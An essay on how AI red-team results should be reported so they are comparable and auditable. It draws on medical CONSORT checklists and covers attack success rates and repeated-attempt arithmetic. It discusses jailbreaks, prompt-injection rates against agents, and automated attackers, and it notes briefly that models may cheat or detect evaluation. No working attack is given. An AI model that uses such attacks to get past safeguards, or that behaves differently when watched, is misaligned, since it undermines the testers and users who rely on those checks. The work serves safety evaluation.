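# Reporting Standards for AI Red Teaming: What a Report Must Disclose to Be Comparable and Auditable

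## What a red-team result claims, and what it takes to compare or audit one

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful or unintended behaviour. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime, or a coding assistant to write malicious software, by wording the request so that the system's safeguards miss it. Developers do this before they release a model and often afterwards, as do governments, specialist firms and academic researchers. Developers publish many of their results in the model reports (also called system cards or model cards) that accompany new models, often as a single percentage.

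The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. American military simulations kept the colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending "red teams" to probe the security of classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming was a way to question a whole plan, including the organisation behind it, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in a finished model. They may be right, but the percentages in red-team results come from this narrower practice.

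### The parts of a test

The **target system** is the exact version of the model under attack, together with its settings, instructions, tools and safeguards during the test. The same model with and without a filter on its answers counts as two target systems. An **attack goal** is one harmful outcome the attacker tries to obtain, such as an answer to one forbidden request. An **attempt** is one try at one goal. Attackers may make many attempts at the same goal, because they reword their requests and because a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

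The **judge** decides whether an attempt worked. It may be a person, a simple program that searches the answer for certain phrases, or another AI model with grading instructions.

The **attack success rate** is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counted as successes. A report has to state which share it gives. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term suggests a share of attacks, but published figures usually give a share of goals, and researchers use different rules for when a goal counts as reached.

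### Finding failures and measuring them

People use red teaming for two purposes that need quite different evidence. One is to find examples of failure. A single transcript of a model producing something it should never produce is enough to show that this can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof". It needs no statistics, and it does not matter that the tester chose the attack because it looked promising. The developer needs enough detail to recognise and repair the fault. But an example does not show how often the system fails.

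The other purpose is measurement. The tester runs a set of goals, counts the successes and reports a rate, which can then be used to compare two systems, two versions of one system, or an old method of attack and a new one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain what such comparisons assume with a hypothetical medical trial, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures are facts about the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better is also inferring something about patients outside the trial, and judging that three-year survival is the right thing to care about, whatever the side effects or the cost. Calling one AI system safer than another because of their success rates requires the same kind of inference and judgement.

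Both kinds of result now affect whether a model stays in use. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases".

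Test results were probably not the only reason for the export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This is compatible with the Amazon researchers' finding, which was an example of a narrow bypass. How much weight Anthropic's result deserves depends on who searched and how. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a given bypass is.

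### Two models and two numbers

Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeeded on 4 of 100 goals against Model A and 8 of 100 against Model B, and calls A safer.

The counts may be perfectly accurate. Whether they support the word "safer" is another matter, and the bare figures leave a good deal open:

- Which versions of A and B did the testers attack, and which safeguards, instructions and tools were active?
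- What were the 100 goals? Were they the same for both models, and would an answer to each one really have done harm?
- How many attempts did each goal receive, and what did it take for a goal to count as reached?
- Who or what made the attacks? Had the developer seen them before, or trained either model to resist them?
- Who or what judged the answers, by what rule, and did the judge make the same kinds of mistake on both models?
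- Would another 100 goals of the same sort have put the models in the same order?
- What result would have changed a decision, such as whether to release A, and did the developer settle that before seeing the figures?
- Did the testers run anything that they then left out?
- Can anyone outside the company look at the records?

Some of the answers could strengthen the claim, and others could undermine it. For example, if the testers made one attempt per goal against A and many against B, the gap might come entirely from how they ran the test.

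### Comparable, auditable and reproducible

Two numbers are **comparable** when they estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and each measures it validly. In the medical example, the estimands would differ if the researchers compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and adding more patients would not fix this. Even when two rates have the same estimand, the measurements can be invalid, for instance because the judge mistakes one model's harmless answers for harmful ones.

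A claim is **auditable** when an outsider with the records can confirm or refute it. The most useful record is the run log, which stores every attempt with its settings, transcript and verdict. An outsider who has the log for Models A and B can recount the successes, re-judge some of the answers and check that both models faced the same goals. Often nobody can do this. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous, and that researchers often left the calculation out of their released code. They add that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers logged their data in detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough. Testers who want an auditable result therefore have to arrange detailed logging before the test begins.

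Readers cannot check the "over 99%" figure for Fable 5, for example, because Anthropic did not publish how many cases it tried or how it varied the technique between cases. The company did report that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This outside opinion, relayed by the company, has some value, but it does not confirm the rate.

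An audit does not require publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Whether this makes a claim auditable depends on what the evaluators see and check. For example, an evaluator who has talked to the staff but never opened the run log cannot vouch for a success rate.

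A result can be comparable but not auditable, or the reverse. If the developer of Models A and B tested both fairly but then deleted the log, the two figures would be comparable, but no one could audit the claim. If the developer kept the log, an auditor might find that the models were tested on different goals, so the figures would not be comparable.

A result is **reproducible** if someone who runs the test again gets much the same result. This is different from being comparable or auditable. A developer may change or withdraw a model within months, and then nobody can repeat the test, though an auditor can still work through the log. A reproducible result can also be invalid, because a judge that consistently misses one kind of failure will produce the same wrong figure every time.

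The quality of a report is also distinct from the quality of the test behind it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described outside researchers who often share a single rate-limited connection to a model, quickly hit usage caps, and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before release. If they disclosed these limits, theirs would be a good report of a limited test, and readers would know not to infer much from a low success rate. The reverse happens when a developer reports months of careful work as a single percentage. Disclosure also cannot fix some weaknesses in a test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. A report can warn readers about this, but it cannot show how the model would have behaved unobserved.

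### How practices differed in 2024

Most of the disagreement over what a red-team result means goes back to the early years of the practice, when people used the same name for very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) documented this by examining six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference where attendees attacked several models. The researchers relied on public accounts, so their survey shows what an outsider could learn at the time. They acknowledge that companies may have done more than they disclosed.

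The purposes of red-team exercises ranged from answering a specific question, such as whether a model posed risks to national security, to searching generally for "harmful" behaviour. General searches were more common, but they did not always find the broad range of problems that developers hoped for. Some testers with little time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get. If few failures were reported in another area, a reader could not tell whether the model was robust there or nobody had tested it.

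The version of the model being tested also varied. Most testers used an interface like the one customers use, while some experts received versions without the safeguards. In some cases the testers seemed to be exploring what a model could do more than trying to break it. Feffer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of team, and the kind chosen largely determined how much time and access the testers had.

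| Who attacked | Access and resources | Costs disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked experts | Usually the ordinary interface, sometimes a version without safeguards; few limits on time or computing | No |
| Crowdworkers or event attendees | The ordinary interface only; about 30 to 50 minutes per task | Usually in part, such as hourly pay |
| Language models | Usually full access to the target's internal parameters; limited mainly by computing and the number of prompts | No |

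The research papers were no more uniform in method. In 20 of the 104, people wrote the attacks and checked the answers by hand. In 42, they used AI models to help, for example by generating test cases. Another 14 used an algorithm that keeps altering a prompt until something goes wrong, and 28 targeted a particular weakness, such as poor coverage of less common languages. Researchers also assumed very different attackers. Some assumed the attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with the training data. These are different threat models, meaning different descriptions of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A success rate measured under one threat model is a poor guide to the success rate under another.

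Reporting was even patchier. Testers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in just one of those. Testers who examined national security or models already open to the public withheld the specifics as too sensitive. Feffer and colleagues accept that reason for withholding the attacks, but note that it hardly applies to costs, which testers did not fully disclose for any exercise. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but no developer held its model back as a result. Developers instead proposed or made various repairs, and outsiders often found it hard to tell whether these had worked.

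Feffer and colleagues concluded that no standard existed for what a red-team report should contain, and warned that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater". They proposed questions for testers to consider before, during and after an exercise, which they described as a starting point. They also proposed that reports state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system had undergone. These items would help a reader judge whether an exercise was serious and what came of it. They are less helpful for interpreting rates, because the developer of Models A and B could supply all four and still leave out how many attempts each goal received and how often the judge was wrong.

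## How medical reporting checklists arose and how their items were chosen

Medical researchers had the same problem decades earlier with randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and then compare their outcomes. Many published reports left out details that readers needed to judge whether the researchers had done this properly. *The Revised CONSORT Statement for Reporting Randomized Trials* (Altman, Schulz and colleagues, 2001) cites some counts of these omissions. Among 67 trial reports in four leading journals in 1979 and 1980, only 30% mentioned whether the people assessing patients knew which treatment each had received. Among 45 reports from 1985, only 27% defined a main outcome. DerSimonian and colleagues, who made the first of these counts, suggested that editors give authors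 a list of items that every report had to include.

Some of the gaps hid bad practice. Sackett (2004), in *The CONSORT STATEMENT*, recalls a meeting of trialists, statisticians and journal editors in Ottawa in the mid-1990s. Everyone there had come across trials described as randomised that were not, doctors who knew in advance which treatment the next patient would get, researchers who redefined an outcome after looking at the data, and patients who were missing from the final analysis. Red-teamers can do much the same by redefining success after reading the model's answers or by leaving awkward attempts out of the count.

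### From two proposals to four versions

In 1994 two groups, the Standards of Reporting Trials (SORT) group and the Asilomar working group, independently published proposals for what a trial report should contain. Drummond Rennie urged them in an editorial in the medical journal JAMA to agree on a single proposal. The Asilomar group still published its own *Checklist of information for inclusion in reports of clinical trials* in April 1996, but the joint version followed that August. *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials* (Begg, Cho and colleagues, 1996) presented it as the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, or CONSORT.

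The first CONSORT checklist had 21 items and a flow chart. *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials* (Altman, 1996), published in the BMJ, explained that authors often hid their procedures behind the single word "randomised". Under the checklist, they would have to describe the procedure, even if they had simply given the new treatment to every other patient. The BMJ, JAMA, the Lancet and some other journals adopted the recommendations. From January 1997, authors had to submit a completed checklist with their paper, showing the page that addressed each item.

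*The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) made mostly practical changes to the first version. It numbered the items, now 22, and separated some that had been combined, such as the choice of outcomes and the calculation of sample size. It also corrected the flow chart, after the trialist Curtis Meinert pointed out that it did not show how many participants entered each phase of a trial.

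The next revision, *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010), drew on nine more years of research into how trial reports mislead. It expanded the list to 25 items, adding items on trial registration, access to the protocol (the plan written before the trial) and funding. Authors now also had to disclose any change to their outcomes after the trial began, because researchers who compared protocols with published papers had found that authors often dropped planned outcomes and reported others. The revision removed the request to report how well the blinding had worked, since there was no evidence that such assessments helped and some reason to doubt that they were valid.

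The current CONSORT checklist has 30 items. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one. They merged the deleted item, on how widely the findings apply, into the item on limitations. The additions cover data and code sharing, authors' conflicts of interest, patient involvement in the research, how researchers looked for harms, how they treated missing data, and how staff actually delivered the treatment. A new section on open science groups the items on registration, the protocol, the analysis plan, data and funding.

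### The rule for choosing items

Moher, Schulz and Altman gave two grounds for including an item in the CONSORT checklist. Either there is evidence that omitting the information is associated with biased estimates of a treatment's effect, or readers need the information to judge whether the findings are reliable or relevant. The first ground is more demanding, and it gave CONSORT its reputation as an evidence-based checklist.

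That reputation is only partly deserved. Sackett classified 9 of the 22 items on the 2001 list as resting on studies that compared trials with and without the feature in question, and the other 13 as resting on expert opinion. Altman had acknowledged in 1996 that common sense dictated whatever the evidence did not. Some items hardly need a study to justify them, such as telling readers which patients took part.

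Under the same rule, the CONSORT group left out funding sources and registration numbers in 2001, although its members thought both highly desirable. The group added both in 2010, after research had linked funders to the size of reported effects and had made a case for registration. Schulz and colleagues regarded approval by an ethics committee as fundamental to a trial but still left it off, because funders strictly enforce ethical review and journals usually cover it in their own instructions. They also left off on-site monitoring because there was neither evidence nor agreement that it mattered.

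### Allocation concealment, the model case

The item with the best-known evidence concerns allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who recruit patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. If a doctor who believes in a new drug can see that the next place in the trial is for the old one, the doctor may enrol a frail patient now and hold back a healthier one until a place for the new drug comes up. The group on the new drug will then start out healthier, even if the order of places was random. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, therefore divide randomisation into two steps, which are generating an unpredictable sequence and hiding it until each patient is in the trial. Researchers can hide it by having recruiters telephone a central office, or by using numbered, opaque, sealed containers.

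According to a history in the James Lind Library, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues found in 1983 that trials showed larger apparent benefits, more often statistically significant, when doctors could learn the assignment before deciding whether to accept a patient. The figures that CONSORT's developers relied on came from *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), by Kenneth Schulz and three colleagues. They took 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses, mainly so that they could compare trials of similar treatments, which each meta-analysis had pooled. They then sorted the trials by how concealment was described in the trial reports and compared the estimated effects, adjusting for other aspects of quality.

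| What the report showed | How far the odds ratio exaggerated the benefit, compared with adequately concealed trials |
|---|---|
| Inadequate concealment | 41% |
| Unclear concealment, because the authors described it partly or not at all | 30% |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. An exaggeration of 41% means multiplying the true odds ratio by 0.59. If a treatment does nothing and 20 of every 100 patients in each group relapse, the odds of relapse are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in both groups, and the true odds ratio is 1. With the average bias from inadequate concealment, the odds in the treated group would appear to be about 0.15, or 13 relapses per 100 patients, so the treatment would seem to prevent about a third of relapses. With the average bias found in trials with unclear concealment, the treated group would appear to have 15 relapses per 100 patients.

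The unclear group matters most for a reporting standard. If authors had left out the method of concealment only to save space, their trials should have resembled the well-concealed ones. On average, they were much more like the poorly concealed ones, so a reader who assumed the concealment was adequate would have been wrong by a large margin.

Some trials use good methods that their papers don't report, though. Sackett describes a study in which Heloisa Soares and colleagues compared the protocols of 56 radiation oncology trials with the published papers. Every trial had concealed its allocation, but only 42% of the papers mentioned it. The omission also hurt the careful researchers, because readers couldn't tell their trials from careless ones.

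Later research found the bias mainly in trials with subjective outcomes, such as pain, and little sign of it in trials with objective outcomes, such as death. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in randomized trials*, a review of 24 studies of this kind, supports the item on concealment. It also supports the item on how researchers generate the random sequence, which Sackett had earlier marked as expert opinion. Where the method of generating the sequence was inadequate or unclear, odds ratios were about 7% more favourable to the treatment (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%).

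*Empirical evidence of bias* found no exaggeration of treatment effects in trials that excluded patients after randomisation, but warned that trial reports might have described exclusions too poorly for a link to show. If hardly anyone discloses a practice, researchers cannot show that it does harm, and the case for requiring disclosure stays weak. A strict demand for evidence can therefore keep some of the items readers most need out of a checklist, including one for red teaming.

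### What made the checklist usable

SORT, which preceded CONSORT, prescribed a rigid structure for trial reports, but it failed in a pilot with an editor and authors. CONSORT's developers learned from this that authors would not accept just any format. Under CONSORT, authors may put the required information anywhere in the article, and an editor can find it quickly using the numbered items and their page references.

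Some numbered items in the 2001 list combined separate requirements. Item 3, for example, covered both who could join a trial and where the researchers collected the data, so an author who had described only the first could still enter a page number and appear to have complied. Schulz and colleagues split such items in 2010 so that each part needed its own page number. They also reworded the item on concealment to call for the actual mechanism and the steps taken to hide the allocation sequence, because authors had been offering what the developers called "imprecise, perhaps banal, assurances". A false account of a specific mechanism, such as a telephone service or a set of sealed envelopes, is harder to invent and easier for someone else to detect than a false statement that allocation was concealed.

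The flow diagram follows participants through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis, giving the numbers in each group and the reasons for losses. Readers can compare the number of people assigned to a treatment with the number in the final result, which the text may misrepresent. Altman and colleagues cite a review of 119 reports whose authors said they had analysed all participants in their original groups. In 15 of them, the authors had left patients out or moved them to a different group.

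A checklist is terse, and Altman noted in 1996 that many researchers did not understand why randomisation mattered. In 2001 he and his colleagues therefore published a companion document explaining the items. For most items, it gives at least one published example of good reporting, then the reason for the item and, where possible, the evidence. Authors who do not know what counts as an adequate description can copy the form of the examples. The developers have updated this document with every later version of the checklist, and in 2025 they added a shorter one that breaks each item into bullet points.

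They also had to get many people to agree. For the 2025 version, Hopewell and colleagues first reviewed published criticisms of the old list and built a database of relevant evidence. They then put the possible changes to an international panel in a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. The survey had 317 participants in the first round and 290 in the third, including statisticians, trial investigators, clinicians, journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty experts then spent two days discussing the results, with anonymous polls where they disagreed. The polls were advisory, and items did not need a fixed share of the votes. Such agreement makes people more willing to use a checklist, but it is not evidence that each item detects bias.

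Schulz and colleagues, who developed the checklist, wrote that nobody should use it to calculate a quality score, since it covers what authors disclose, not what they should have done.

### Spread to other kinds of research

The basic list suits a trial with two groups of individually randomised patients. Researchers wrote extensions for other designs, such as pilot trials and trials that randomise whole clinics or villages, and for the reporting of harms. One extension, *Reporting randomised trials of social and psychological interventions*, took the approach beyond biomedicine. Other researchers wrote separate guidelines on the same model: STARD for studies of diagnostic tests, STROBE for observational studies, PRISMA for reviews that pool earlier studies, and SPIRIT for trial protocols.

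With so many lists, authors needed help finding the right one. The EQUATOR Network collects guidelines for health research and advises people who want to write new ones. *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals* (Hopewell, Altman and colleagues, 2008) described the network as a new initiative. Red teaming will probably need a similar arrangement, with a short common list and additions for particular targets, because a report on an agent that can send emails and run code needs details that would be meaningless for a chatbot.

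### A test for red-team items

Red teaming cannot yet apply CONSORT's evidence rule as it stands. Schulz and his co-authors could measure the effect of poor concealment because others had already collected many trials of similar treatments. Red-teamers rarely test the same version of a model often enough, and describe their methods well enough, for anyone to do the equivalent. But two questions capture most of what the rule achieved:

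1. Could a reader who lacks this information mistake a weak result for a strong one?
2. Could someone with access to the records check what the report states?

Simple arithmetic can often answer the first question. Suppose Models A and B are equally robust, and each attempt at a goal has an independent 4% chance of success. A tester who makes one attempt per goal should expect 4 successes in 100 goals. A tester who makes two should expect 100 × (1 − 0.96²), or about 8. The developer would therefore get the reported figures by making one attempt per goal against A and two against B, and the claim that A is safer would be unfounded. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the report. It also satisfies the second question, because an auditor can count the attempts in the run log.

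A statement that "experienced experts tested the model extensively" satisfies the first question but not the second. Who attacked and for how long matters a great deal, but an auditor has nothing to compare with "extensively". The remedy, which CONSORT's developers used for concealment, is to replace the assurance with details: how many people attacked the model, how many hours each spent, and what access they had.

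Other items fail the first question. Readers may want to know about a developer's safety principles or a model's other evaluations, but leaving these out does not make 4 out of 100 look better than it is. They can go in the report without being on a minimum list.

The second question matters because, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledged, a checklist may tempt authors to report what it requires instead of what they did. They advised editors and reviewers to compare papers with protocols, trial registers and regulators' websites. Red-team reports seldom have such outside records, so an item that nobody can check may do harm by making a result seem more credible than it should.

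### Where the medical analogy fails

Most diseases behave the same after a drug trial is published as they did before, although bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic. People who attack AI systems read the published reports, learn which methods fail and try others. A low success rate therefore describes the attacks that the testers used, and it predicts the success of future attacks less well as attackers improve. For this reason, the origin and date of the attacks matter far more than any comparable detail in a drug trial.

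The target of a red-team test can also change after testing, whereas a tablet on sale ten years after its trial contains the same compound. A developer can change a model's instructions or filters in any week, often without changing the name customers see, and the old result may not hold for the new combination. The new filter on Fable 5 was one such change. CONSORT has no item for how long a finding remains valid, and a red-team standard needs something close to one.

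CONSORT recommends describing treatments fully enough for others to replicate them. A developer should not describe a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot in that much detail, because others could use it. But that danger does not justify withholding the number of attempts, the judge's error rate, or the costs that Feffer and colleagues wanted disclosed.

The largest difference between medical reporting and AI red teaming is probably who can require disclosure. Medical journals could refuse to publish research that didn't meet their standards, and some did. Since 1991, the BMJ has refused trials that were not truly randomised. Many journals were less strict. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) examined the 2014 author instructions of 168 leading journals and found that 106 mentioned CONSORT, 44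 required authors to use it, and 38 required a completed checklist with the submission. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) found that reporting was well short of complete even in journals that endorsed the checklist. A developer that publishes a model report on its own website has no editor, so it decides which items to answer unless a regulator, a large customer or an outside evaluator makes disclosure a condition of something it wants.

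## Stating what was tested and what the success rate measures

The name of an AI model may not be enough to identify what was tested, because the same model can be offered with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. An attack that fails on Fable might well succeed on Mythos, so a report needs to identify the safeguards as well as the underlying model.

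### What identifies the target system

Developers save many snapshots of a **model version** during training and sometimes test one and release another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the evaluations used the final snapshot unless otherwise specified, but the tests of its cybersecurity safeguards used an earlier one. Anthropic is confident that the results carry over because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. That may be right, and the disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. A report on Models A and B should likewise give the exact version of each and the dates of the test.

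**System instructions** are the text that a developer or business places before the user's conversation. In one set of child safety tests, an artificial user tried to steer Opus 5 towards harm over several messages. The model behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations without system instructions and in 99% with a near-final version of those used on Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai. Anthropic credits the instructions for improvements of this kind, but some of the gap could come from extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering. The 99% comes only from runs with extended thinking, while the 86% combines runs with and without it.

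Extended thinking is one of the **sampling and reasoning settings**, and it can raise or lower the attack success rate. Anthropic tested several models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding environments, 7.03% of attempts succeeded with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. In a web browser, the rate was higher with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). A reader who didn't know the setting could not tell whether to adjust a reported rate up or down.

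The tools available to the model can matter even more. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Neither test used additional safeguards.

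A report must also name the **safeguards** that were on. In the browser tests on Opus 4.8, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08% with "auto mode", which combines a filter on incoming material with another on the agent's actions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, which drew on an earlier system card, gave 0.5% for the same model with safeguards on. Anthropic may have changed the safeguards in between, but readers can't tell from the phrase "with safeguards" alone.

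The same uncertainty affects comparisons between companies. In a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injection attacks, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public APIs, which may have included safeguards. Opus 5 did better than all the others. Hidden safeguards on the rival models would, if anything, make that result more impressive, but a reader still can't tell how much of each rival's score is due to the model rather than to safeguards.

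Some safeguards pass a request to a different model. Claude Fable 5, for example, can pass requests it refuses to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 retried the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Red-teamers face the same problem, because a harmful answer from the fallback model still reaches the customer even though the model named in the report did not write it. The report should state whether fallback was on and which model produced each counted answer.

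The last item is the **attacker's access**, meaning what the attacker can see and change. To test Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic used another AI model as the attacker. This attacker could call Opus 5 up to 400 times, learned when a safeguard had blocked it, and could rewind to an earlier state and try something else. An attacker who gets no such feedback, or who loses an account after a few suspicious requests, would probably do worse. Access to settings also matters, because programmers can often change how randomly a model chooses its words, while users of a chat app usually cannot.

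### What the rate is an estimate of

Readers need to know both what the testers attacked and what the success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues break the second down into four choices.

1. **The success criterion** defines which answers count as harmful. It is the standard that an ideal expert would apply, and the judge is only an imperfect stand-in for that expert. Precision alone is not enough. A tester could count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which would be perfectly precise and have nothing to do with safety.
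2. **The distribution of goals** is the wider population that the tested goals represent, such as all the requests that a developer's fraud policy forbids, or the harmful requests that real users make.
3. **The attack conditions** cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether they could develop attacks on the target system itself or only on some other model.
4. **The aggregation rule** turns the results of individual attempts into a single rate. It might count the share of goals reached on one attempt, or the share reached at least once in fifty.

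Together these define the estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. It is the probability that an attacker working under the stated conditions will reach a goal drawn from the stated population, according to the stated criterion and counting rule. The published rate estimates this probability.

They then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. **Conceptual coherence** requires that the estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this condition. **Measurement validity** requires that each rate measures its estimand accurately.

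When a developer compares two systems, the estimands should differ only in the target, with the same criterion, goals, conditions and counting rule. The procedure may still need to differ. For example, to compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language. Using the same procedure also does not guarantee a valid comparison, because a judge may make more mistakes on one system's answers than on the other's.

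Goals can also fail to represent the population a report names. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten of which were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering one of the ten would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails. The researchers who compiled the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that models were breaking the policy.

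Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because nobody has matched the goals for difficulty. A model may fail more often on fraud than on hate speech only because the testers wrote more obviously harmful requests about hate speech. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of goals are samples of what users ask, since the rates then estimate how often each kind of failure happens in use.

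### One try against 392

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attack methods is a clear case of mismatched counting. They introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies a model's sampling settings, and compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an established method that searches for text to add to a request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one.

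Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how many answers each success rate was based on. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge then decided whether it was harmful. In effect, the method succeeded if any of the 392 tries did. The older method improved its added text over 500 steps, but then drew only one answer per goal.

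With 392 tries, even a weak attack looks strong. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The figures of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't establish which method is better. The newer method might still do better if both had the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older one 392 tries as well, using the intermediate versions of its text that the search produces.

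To test how much the sampling settings contributed, they also drew 49 answers per goal under each combination of settings. On the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed at about 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its words most randomly. But the share of goals reached at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Most of the settings' apparent effect came from combining varied answers with many tries. On the smaller 7B model, the single-try rate rose more noticeably, so the settings probably had some effect of their own there.

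An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods gave each method about 50 tries per goal but sent each unaltered request, with no attack method applied, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it reported success rates of 0.31 for the unaltered requests, 0.88 for the best method, and less than 0.6 for most of the others. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 0.83.

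The comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is rough because the judge was not the one used in the earlier study. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, so 0.83 does not mean that the model gave dangerous answers to 83% of them. Still, the result undermines the claim that the elaborate methods were better than simply asking again. Anyone who proposes a new attack and gives it 50 tries should also give the plain request 50 tries.

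Meta released the Llama 2 models in 2023, so the success rates of attacks on them are weak evidence about current systems. The lesson about counting still applies to any model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual rule for repeated attempts is **best-of-K**, under which a goal counts as reached if any of K attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a goal has probability p of success, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

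1 − (1 − p)^K.

In the running example, attacks succeeded on 4 of 100 goals against Model A. If each attempt had a 4% chance on every goal, ten attempts per goal would raise the expected rate to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. But the same 4% could come from four goals on which every attempt succeeds and 96 on which every attempt fails, in which case more attempts would not change the rate.

| How Model A could produce a 4% rate on one attempt | Expected rate with 10 attempts | Expected rate with 100 attempts |
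|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 4% chance on all 100 goals | 33.5% | 98.3% |
| Each attempt has a 50% chance on 8 goals and none on the other 92 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Every attempt succeeds on 4 goals and none on the other 96 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A developer would need different fixes in these cases. Four goals that always succeed suggest a few specific gaps, whereas a small chance of success on every goal suggests that the model's refusals are generally unreliable.

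The pattern can also reverse the comparison with Model B when only the number of attempts per goal changes. Suppose A has a 4% chance of failing on each attempt at every goal, while B always fails on the same eight goals and never on the others, so its rate stays at 8%. With one attempt per goal, A looks twice as safe. With two, A's expected rate is 7.8%, almost level with B's. With three, it is 11.5%, making B the safer model, and with ten it is 33.5%.

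The average success rate per attempt only sets limits on the best-of-K rate. The best-of-K rate counts each goal at most once, however many attempts succeed, so it is highest when every goal is equally vulnerable and lowest when all the successes fall on a few goals. If 4% of attempts succeed, the expected best-of-10 rate can be anywhere from 4% to 33.5%.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show how much this matters in practice. The company gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario and reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. With thinking on and without additional safeguards, the results were:

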